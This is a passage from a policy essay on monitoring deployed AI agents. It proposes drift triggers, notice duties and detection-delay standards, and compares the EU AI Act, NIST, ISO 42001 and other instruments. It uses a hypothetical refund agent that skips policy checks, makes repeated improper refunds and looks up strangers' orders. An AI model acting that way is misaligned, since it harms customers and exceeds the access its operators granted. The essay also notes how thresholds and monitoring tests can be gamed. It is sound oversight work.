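The table applies the idea to three cases. In the first, the provider of an agent product lowers the default for how long the model reasons. In the second, the payment firm makes the refund amount optional in its tool and refunds the whole order if the amount is missing. In the third, the agent gradually stores notes that lead it to choose bad parameters.

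| Case | Party | Knew | Controlled | Should have told the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's change | Provider | The change and its date, but not its full effect | The default | What changed, when and in which versions |
| | Deployer | The effect on its refunds, if it measured them | Whether the agent could keep paying | Dated examples of the fault |
| | Tool supplier | Perhaps an odd pattern of calls | Limits on its own tool | That the pattern had changed |
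| New tool schema | Provider | The schema in each request, but not the retailer's rules | How well the model fills in parameters | Known weaknesses, such as omitting optional fields |
| | Deployer | Which parameters its refund rules relied on | Whether to accept the new schema | Which parameters it relied on |
| | Tool supplier | The change and its consequence | The schema and its release date | Both, before the release |
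| Accumulated memory | Provider | That irrelevant notes can alter tool calls, if it had tested for this | The memory feature, if it supplied one | That weakness, and how to inspect and delete notes |
| | Deployer | The notes, if it logged them | What the agent could store, and for how long | Examples of harmful notes |
| | Tool supplier | Which parameter values are risky | The tool's defaults and limits | Which values need a check |

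The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 resemble the first case. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback and had not yet connected its changes with the harm, so a duty to report only harmful changes would have achieved little at first. If Anthropic had been required to report every change of a certain kind, customers would have had dates to compare with their own records.

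Tool changes are common, at least among publicly listed tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public registry of Model Context Protocol tool servers. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. For 370 servers, the address moved to a different host, and the protocol did not notify existing users.

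Many of these changes were probably harmless, because any rewritten description counted as a silent change. The typical server in the registry is also obscure, with a median of one GitHub star, so a payment firm might well be more careful. But the registry doesn't record versions of the tool definitions, so a change like the optional refund amount would not appear in its data.

In the memory case, the provider may have no event to announce. It can warn about the weakness in general, but only someone with access to the retailer's stored notes can find the note causing trouble.

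### The deployer's duty to act and the provider's duty to give notice

The best argument for giving the deployer the first duty is that it can limit the harm soonest. The retailer can switch off its refund tool within minutes, without knowing the cause. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that deployers and the companies that build agent systems understand the context better than model providers, who can't anticipate every risk of a particular combination of tools. Risk management therefore has to continue after deployment. The article also accepts that model providers can handle some risks more reliably, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data.

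Deployers can also prevent some surprises. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats using a general model name instead of a fixed version as a fault in the deployer's own code. Kraishan suggests that users save a tool server's host and a digital fingerprint of its software, and raise an alert if either changes.

The main objection is that the deployer may have to answer for something it couldn't have known. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that putting the full burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

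Abraham and Bucknall argue for duties on providers. They propose three kinds of trigger:

- **Capability triggers** require a new evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change beyond a threshold, or when a dangerous ability appears.
- **Drift triggers** require updated documentation when answers to a large set of test prompts shift beyond a threshold.
- **Component triggers** require disclosure within a fixed period when the provider changes parts such as built-in instructions, safety classifiers, routing or the computing budget for each answer.

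Component triggers would help the retailer most, because the provider doesn't have to know whether a change did harm. They could also produce many notices about trivial changes, so a machine-readable feed that the retailer can match with its alarms would be more useful than emails. Providers may have good reason to hide some details of safety classifiers from attackers, but they could still disclose the date of a change.

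*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, suggests that longer notice of a model's retirement helps. Length of notice was the provider policy most clearly associated with whether applications broke. Only 8% of affected applications left the provider, so providers would probably lose few customers by giving longer notice. The study also recommends putting warnings in the model's responses, so that they reach the running software rather than an email inbox.

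Voluntary promises may not be enough. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), OpenAI and Mistral both promise at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but each gave about three months for its model in the study. A retirement is easier to notice than a change under the same name, so this evidence only indirectly supports a duty to announce silent changes.

The two duties are compatible. The deployer should act first because it can contain the harm, and whoever made the change should then explain it and help repair it. Who pays for the loss is a separate question. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes that each party document its obligations, and the limits of its power to intervene, for the parties that depend on it. A large bank could write this requirement into its contracts, but a small retailer usually has to accept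 a provider's standard terms. This is a good argument for making notice a legal duty.

### Three triggers for the refund agent

The retailer could write one trigger for each kind of failure. The people in the table are invented, but a real trigger would also use names.

| Part | Drift | Sequence-level behaviour | Tool-use deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Refund runs per day that pay without a policy check | One customer's refunds over 30 days | Look-ups of other customers' orders in one run |
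| Threshold | 35 or more (March average: 20) | The next refund would bring the total above $200 | Two or more, or any such data in a message |
| Evidence to preserve | The day's traces, model and product versions, tool schemas, a copy of memory | Messages and tool calls from that customer's refund runs, and the notes they read | The full trajectory, the database access log and any message sent |
| Responsible person | Ana Ruiz, refunds manager; deputy Paul Webb | Tom Beck, fraud lead; deputy Ines Moreau | Ruth Lind, privacy officer; deputy Sam Okoro |
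| Deadline | Two hours | One working day, with the refund on hold | 30 minutes |
| Required action | Send refunds without a policy check to staff for approval, and start the canary tasks | Approve or refuse the refund, and check for linked accounts | End the run, find out who received the data, and withdraw the look-up tool unless the fault is clearly limited to that run |
| Condition for resuming | The cause is known and repaired, 500 canary runs include at most 20 skipped checks, and Ruiz signs | Beck records a decision and a new limit for the customer | The repaired tool blocks all of 100 seeded look-ups, and Lind signs |

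If the runs are independent and the rate is the same as in March, chance alone would produce a day with 35 or more unchecked refunds about once in two years. If the average rose to 30 a day, the drift alarm would go off after about five days. At 50 a day, it would almost certainly go off on the first day, and the approvals would take staff less than two hours. An agent that still skipped checks at May's rate would pass the test for resuming about one time in a hundred.

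The refund tool enforces the $200 limit itself, so Beck's deadline protects the waiting customer more than the retailer's money. If several customers reach the limit after the agent has read the same memory note, Beck should treat these cases as one fault in the agent and call Ruiz.

The threshold for look-ups allows for customers who mistype an order number. The software blocks and logs a single such look-up. If neither Lind nor Okoro responds within 30 minutes, the software withdraws the look-up tool from all runs. Lind must also check whether the law sets a deadline for reporting the leak. Even after 100 successful blocks, up to about 3% of such look-ups could still get through, so the retailer should keep testing the repair.

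### Too many alarms, convenient thresholds and staff without power

Triggers stop working when they create more duties than staff can carry out. Since most alarms about rare failures are false, the retailer has to choose which ones to review, but it shouldn't base that choice only on the size of the team.

According to FinCEN, the US agency that enforces rules against money laundering, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its detection software for at least five years and still had too few people to review them. Employees and a regulator had warned against the caps. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in 2018 and later fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at the bank, $450,000. FinCEN's director criticised the bank for manipulating its software instead of increasing capacity.

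A retailer with more alarms than its staff can handle can also give the agent less to do. If staff can review 12 alarms a day and the monitor raises 24, the retailer could limit the agent to small refunds until it has a better detector or more reviewers. Someone who doesn't have to answer the alarms should approve any change to an alarm threshold, and staff should regularly read a few cases that fall just below it.

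Companies may also arrange their work to stay below a threshold in a law or contract. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might adjust a model through prompts instead of further training, so it can argue that it hasn't made a "substantial modification", even if the effect is the same. A provider that had to disclose any change of more than five points on a test could avoid disclosure by making three changes of four points each. Measuring the total change since the last disclosed version would prevent this. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could also optimise for the test while their models drift in other ways. They suggest changing the test questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

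A trigger can also make somebody responsible without giving them the power to act. Suppose Ruiz has two hours to respond but needs the sales director's permission to restrict refunds. If the director doesn't answer, Ruiz will miss the deadline and may take the blame. She needs the technical permission to restrict the agent herself at any hour, and an assurance that the company won't punish her for a reasonable false alarm. A needless two-hour stop would delay only about 60 refunds.

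*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* makes it a condition of deployment that people practise the incident plan. The retailer could ask Ruiz to use her own account to withdraw the refund tool during a Sunday evening drill. If she has to call the sales director first, the trigger should name the sales director instead.

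## What standards and laws require, and what a standard for live agents should specify

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards would have required the retailer to write triggers as specific as its three. Several require or encourage companies to monitor their AI systems, and some set deadlines for reporting harm. But none of those discussed here specifies how quickly a deployer must detect a change in an agent's behaviour, or what it should compare that behaviour with.

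### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed, binding monitoring rules only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Some AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, also count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but a shop's refund agent built in the same way normally would not.

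*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or a "substantial modification". It lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. The maker of any other agent has to decide whether the log needs the parameters of tool calls.

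A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The definition doesn't require the change to be deliberate, so a provider's silent model update might count. Accumulated memory is a harder case, because the provider could argue that it foresaw the change.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties under the Act. Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would help Ruiz if she needed the sales director's permission to restrict refunds. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its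 use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

How well a deployer has to monitor therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions. The deployer has to compare policy checks with the first month's figures every week if the instructions require it, but could follow instructions that cover only errors and outages exactly and miss the drift.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A deployer could delete its March records by the end of September and then be unable to compare the agent's behaviour in autumn with its behaviour in March. Article 26 calls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer, but it doesn't mention baselines.

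The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, which could cover a complaints agent that wrongly tells the refund agent to pay. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, from the Act's preamble, describes such monitoring as key to managing risks from systems that continue to learn. Article 72 does not specify how often providers must analyse the data or how large a change matters.

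The EU had planned a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to replace this with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2, 2027. The stated benefit is flexibility for providers. The guidance could still specify baselines and detection delays, but providers would not have to use the template.

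### Reporting deadlines and postponed dates

The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider normally has up to 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of one. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that can't reach the provider must report the incident itself.

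These deadlines do not speed up detection, because they run from the moment somebody becomes aware of an incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of potentially harmful patterns as one aim of the reports. Most of the refund agent's faults would not be reported, because the reports cover serious incidents, which involve harm such as death, major damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Six improper refunds of $90 would probably not qualify.

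During an investigation, Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Deleting a harmful note from an agent's memory could be such a change, which is another reason to copy the memory first.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The July regulation set December 2, 2027 as the date for systems in the eight areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It postponed only the part of the Act that contains Articles 12 and 26 and the rules on which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter, kept the general date of August 2, 2026, but they seem to have no high-risk systems to cover until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the later dates for incident reporting.

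The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes such a system as "substantially modified". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption is poorly suited to drift. An agent that screens job applicants could go on the market in November 2027 and behave very differently by 2029 because of its memory or a supplier's data. If its design had stayed the same, the monitoring duties might never apply to it. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether a new model under an old name counts as a change of design.

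The Act goes some way towards requiring notice between companies. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and services, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July regulation added fines for breaches. Article 25 exempts publicly available tools under free and open-source licences, other than general-purpose AI models. An agreement could require a payment firm to tell the provider about a new tool schema, but the deployer isn't a party to the agreement and would hear of the change only if the provider passed the news on.

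Little in the law is specific to agents. The July regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine, but this creates no monitoring duty. The European Commission notes that autonomy and tool use can help decide whether a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk, and calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

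### NIST's open questions

NIST AI 800-4 lists questions that practitioners could not answer in 2025, but it contains no requirements. Rao and colleagues record "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "What criteria should trigger a re-evaluation?", as well as the question of when re-evaluation should stop. Participants also asked whether anyone had established baselines, who should monitor, who should repair the damage after an incident, and how to spare customers the work of checking.

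One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Existing standards and laws also differ in their terms. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the term "AI system" has different meanings in the EU AI Act and the ISO standards it assessed. A company that follows both may therefore first have to work out whether they cover the same product.

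NIST's work on agents has a wider scope. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the initiative addresses how agents work together, how they prove their identity, and security. The law firm Pillsbury also describes a strand on testing, evaluation and assurance, where rules on baselines and detection delay would naturally belong. NIST's standards are voluntary, but Pillsbury expects this work could influence procurement requirements and what supervisors expect of regulated companies. A deployer might then have to follow the standards to win a contract.

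### Other standards, bank guidance and US commitments

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can have an outside body certify them. It requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. Its list of controls includes monitoring systems in operation and recording event logs. A company that planned to check the refund agent's average accuracy once a quarter, and reliably did so, could pass a certification audit.

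Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is the only instrument here written specifically for agents. It is voluntary too. It recommends that companies keep testing agents after deployment, decide what to log, and set alert thresholds. The response should match the severity of the problem, from a scheduled review to stopping the agent. Companies choose the thresholds and time limits themselves.

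Banks have the longest experience with rules of this kind. In guidance issued in 2011, SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary. They also told banks to compare a model's results with actual outcomes and with other models, and to act when results fell outside limits the bank had set beforehand. Revised guidance replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI. In the EU, a bank that deploys a high-risk system meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the financial sector's rules on internal governance.

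US states have focused on companies that develop the most powerful models. California requires these developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law imposes a duty on a retailer that uses another company's model.

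The newest US commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but it is not yet clear whether those standards will cover monitoring after release.

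| Instrument | Binding? | Specific to agents? | Frequency | Baseline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | No | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no interval | None | Suspend and notify if there is a risk; report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| NIST AI 800-4 | No | No | Open question | Open question | Open question |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | The company decides | The company decides | The company corrects departures from its own rules |
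| Singapore's framework | No | Yes | Continuing, with no maximum delay | None prescribed | The company sets alert thresholds and responses |
| SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | No, but bank supervisors used it | No | At least once a year | Actual outcomes and other models | Results outside the bank's own limits |
| California and New York laws | Yes, for developers of the most powerful models | No | None | None | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
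| White House commitments | No | No | Standards due January 31, 2027 | Standards due January 31, 2027 | Standards due January 31, 2027 |

### Would a compliant deployer have noticed?

Suppose each of these standards and laws applied to the retailer, and the retailer did exactly what they require or recommend. The refund agent failed in three ways: its refunds without a policy check rose from 20 to 50 a day, it gave one customer six $90 refunds, and it looked up strangers' orders.

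| Instrument | Drift | Six refunds | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the provider's instructions or monitoring plan covered policy checks | Probably not | Only if someone compared logged order numbers with requests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the retailer had chosen to measure it | Only if the retailer had chosen to measure it | Only if the retailer had chosen to measure it |
| Singapore's framework | Probably, if an alert threshold covered policy checks | Only if the retailer also added up refunds by customer | Perhaps, if it treated access to personal data as a high risk |
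| SR 11-7 | Probably, but perhaps only at the yearly review | Perhaps, in a review of outcomes | Unlikely, since the customer received a correct answer |
| NIST AI 800-4, state laws and White House commitments | No | No | No |

A yearly review is far too slow to catch drift. By May, the agent was making three more wrong payments a day than in March. If a review had taken place just before the change, the retailer could have made about 1,100 extra wrong payments before the next review.

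The six refunds are the hardest to catch, because none of these instruments explicitly requires a deployer to link runs by customer. Article 72 comes closest because it includes analysis of interaction between AI systems, but this case involves only one agent. The logs might well record all six payments as separate events, but nobody is required to add them up.

For the look-ups, the evidence might also be in the logs. The missing requirement is to compare what the agent did with what the customer had asked for. Singapore's framework would probably bring a careful company closest to making this comparison, but a careless company could claim to follow the framework with an alert threshold that is never reached.

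### Setting a maximum detection delay

A useful standard would set the longest acceptable detection delay for each level of harm. Such a limit covers late data and weak tests as well as how often staff check, whereas an instruction to "monitor weekly" covers only the last of these. The limits below use the four-level severity scale that Boston and colleagues adapted. They are suggestions based on the refund agent, and other agents may need quite different ones.

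| Severity | Longest delay before the alarm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | None: software checks the action before it happens. If that is impossible, 15 minutes | The agent sends customers other people's addresses |
| Critical | Two days | Refunds without a policy check double |
| Marginal | 30 days | The agent asks for details it already has |
| Negligible | No limit, but staff review the log every quarter | The agent looks up the same order twice |

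Fifteen minutes is achievable for at least some serious faults, since OpenAI's monitoring flagged its September incident within that time. For the critical level, the retailer can calculate the cost of a delay. Three extra wrong payments a day, at $40 each, would cost $240 over two days and $3,600 over 30.

A time limit means little unless the standard also states how large a change the monitor must detect, and how reliably. The drift trigger goes off when 35 refunds are made without a policy check in one day. If the daily average of such refunds doubled from 20 to 40, the alarm would sound on the first day about four times in five, and within two days more than 95% of the time. The trigger would therefore meet a requirement to detect a doubling with 90% probability within two days, but not within one. Lowering the threshold to 32 would meet the one-day requirement, but the retailer would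 then have a false alarm about every four and a half months instead of every two years.

An auditor can also check a claim made under this form of requirement. The retailer can repeatedly insert the stated change into copies of its traces and count how often the alarm sounds in time.

Deployers of low-volume agents need another way to comply. If an agent handles ten runs a day, the 790 reviews needed to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 2% would take 79 days, and no statistical method can reduce that to two days. These deployers should be able to comply by checking every risky action before it happens, or by limiting what the agent can do so that even an undetected fault does little harm.

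The standard should also list the events that trigger re-evaluation regardless of the schedule, such as a model update or wider permissions. It could require canary tasks the same day and the full regression set within a week.

The standard should also answer NIST's question about when to stop re-evaluating an agent. Re-evaluation can end once the deployer has revoked the agent's credentials and deleted or handed over its memory. Switching off the agent isn't quite enough, because the credentials may still work and another agent may read the memory.

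### Baselines that an auditor can check

A deployer should have to keep a documented anchor for as long as the agent is in use. The record needs few items:

- the dates and the number of runs, separately for each type of task
- the model, product and tool versions at the time
- the evidence that the agent was working properly
- how much its results varied when nothing had changed
- who may replace the anchor, and on what grounds

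The third item guards against a baseline that includes a fault, such as the audit agent's treating every document as an invoice. The fourth is needed to tell drift from ordinary inconsistency.

A standard should require deployers to measure this variation by repeating identical tasks, and to measure it again after an approved change. It should not set one acceptable figure for all agents, because an agent that writes marketing copy can vary a great deal without doing harm, while one that calculates tax should hardly vary at all.

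Deployers should replace the anchor only after an approved change, not because time has passed. Someone other than the person who answers the alarms should approve the replacement, and deployers should keep the old anchor on file. Otherwise a team with too many alarms could stop them by declaring the agent's current behaviour normal.

### Named people, notice and proof

The standard's rules on triggers should require a named person and a deputy with the power to restrict the agent, as well as a deadline and a minimum action. The IAPP, a professional association, tells EU deployers that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and asks for evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they must intervene, to whom they escalate and what happened. It has also found that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems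 in question.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell providers about risks. For drift, information has to travel the other way too, including news of changes that the provider considers harmless. A standard could require these notices:

| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | Planned changes to the model, defaults, built-in instructions, routing or safety classifiers | 14 days before |
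| Provider | Deployer | Urgent security repairs, if necessary without technical details | The same day |
| Tool supplier | Provider and deployer | New tool descriptions, parameters or result formats | 14 days before |
| Deployer | Provider or tool supplier | Dated examples of a confirmed fault, without personal data | Two working days after confirmation |

Two weeks should give the retailer time to run its regression set and arrange extra reviews. Providers will object that they change something almost every day, so the duty should cover only listed kinds of change, like Abraham and Bucknall's component triggers. A provider should also announce when it tests a change on a small share of traffic. Otherwise some customers would have an unexplained fault that others can't reproduce.

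Finally, a deployer should have to prove that its monitoring works. At least once a year, and after any change to the monitor, it should plant examples of all three failures and record how many reach a person who recognises them. It should also record the uncertainty in that result and the false-alarm rate, because a monitor could catch every planted fault by flagging every run. For agents that can do serious harm, someone outside the team should design the test. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". An outside test would partly answer this, though the outsider may still depend on the deployer for data and payment.

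### Objections

Monitoring depends on what the agent does. Participants in the NIST workshops described companies that calculate their metrics differently for each use, which prevents them from building shared monitoring tools. A measure such as policy checks per refund wouldn't suit every agent. The proposed requirements let the deployer choose the measure but fix the form of the promise, meaning the size of change, the time and the probability. Two deployers' results may therefore not be comparable. An auditor will also need to know enough about refunds or hiring to see when a company has chosen a measure that would never show a problem.

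Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". This applies more to rules about particular models or detection methods than to limits on delay, because how quickly a wrong payment does harm depends little on which model made it. But agents are getting faster and handling more runs, and two days of faults will do more damage at 100,000 runs a day than at 1,000. The standard could also limit the number of harmful actions before an alarm, and keep all its figures in an annex that the standards body reviews every year.

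Detailed standards also take time to write. The EU cited late standards as one reason for delaying its rules on high-risk systems, by 16 months for the eight areas. A short standard published in 2027 with a few provisional figures would be more useful than a complete one published in 2030.

Small deployers bear the highest costs relative to their traffic. Reviewing 50 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily runs costs the retailer $250 a day, or 25 cents per run. A shop that has ten runs a day and reviews them all pays $5 per run, 20 times as much. A test with 500 canary runs would equal 50 days of the shop's ordinary traffic.

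EU law lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, among other concessions. Orrick notes that the July regulation extended several such measures to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. These measures reduce paperwork more than monitoring work. It would help more if the provider of an agent product ran canary tasks and seeded tests once for each version and published the results for all its customers. The shop would still have to check its own tools and memory, but it could reduce that work by having the refund tool enforce low limits and by not giving the agent memory.

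Privacy is the hardest objection to answer fully, because better detection often needs more personal data. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details in an incident report can identify a user even when the agent's identifier doesn't. According to other work they cite, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

Some of the proposed duties need no personal data. For example, notices to providers can contain dates and artificial examples that reproduce the fault. But detecting six refunds to one customer requires a history of that customer's refunds. A standard should base the retention period on the longest pattern the deployer has committed to detecting. The retailer's $600 limit covers 12 months, so the retailer needs to keep its coded refund records for that long, but not the conversations. If a deployer can't justify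 keeping even these records, it should lower the agent's limits instead.

### Fixed numbers or a duty to justify

A standard could set the same numbers for every deployer, or it could require each deployer to set and justify its own. ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's framework and most of the EU's monitoring rules are close to the second approach, but they call for less justification than the specification here.

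Prescribed numbers are easy to check. A regulator can see whether an alarm came within two days without debating whether two days was reasonable, and a small business doesn't need a statistician to choose a limit. But the same number may be far too strict for an agent that recommends films and dangerously lax for one that orders medicines. Companies also tend to work towards whatever the rule measures. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, which they called Goodhart's law, and the habit of measuring whatever is easiest to observe.

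A duty to justify adapts to each case and makes the deployer think about how its agent could do harm. But the deployer has an interest in the conclusion. It could set its limits to suit its staffing, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps, and defend them with a well-written explanation. Regulators would need skilled staff to challenge thousands of such documents.

The best compromise is probably to set default numbers and let deployers depart from them if they give written reasons. A company that wants a longer delay would have to estimate the extra harm, show test results and get approval from someone who doesn't answer the alarms. The retailer could justify taking three days instead of two to detect a doubling of refunds issued without a policy check, since the third day would cost it roughly $80, but a pharmacy could hardly use the same argument to justify taking longer to detect wrong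 doses.

Agents that can do serious harm should meet three requirements without exception: a check before any irreversible action that could cause such harm, a named person with the power to stop the agent, and a monitor that someone has tested. These requirements hardly depend on the type of agent, and new models are unlikely to make them obsolete. Small deployers could adopt the defaults as they stand, without doing their own analysis. The defaults would have to start as educated guesses, so the standards body should collect the delays that deployers achieve in their tests and revise the numbers accordingly.
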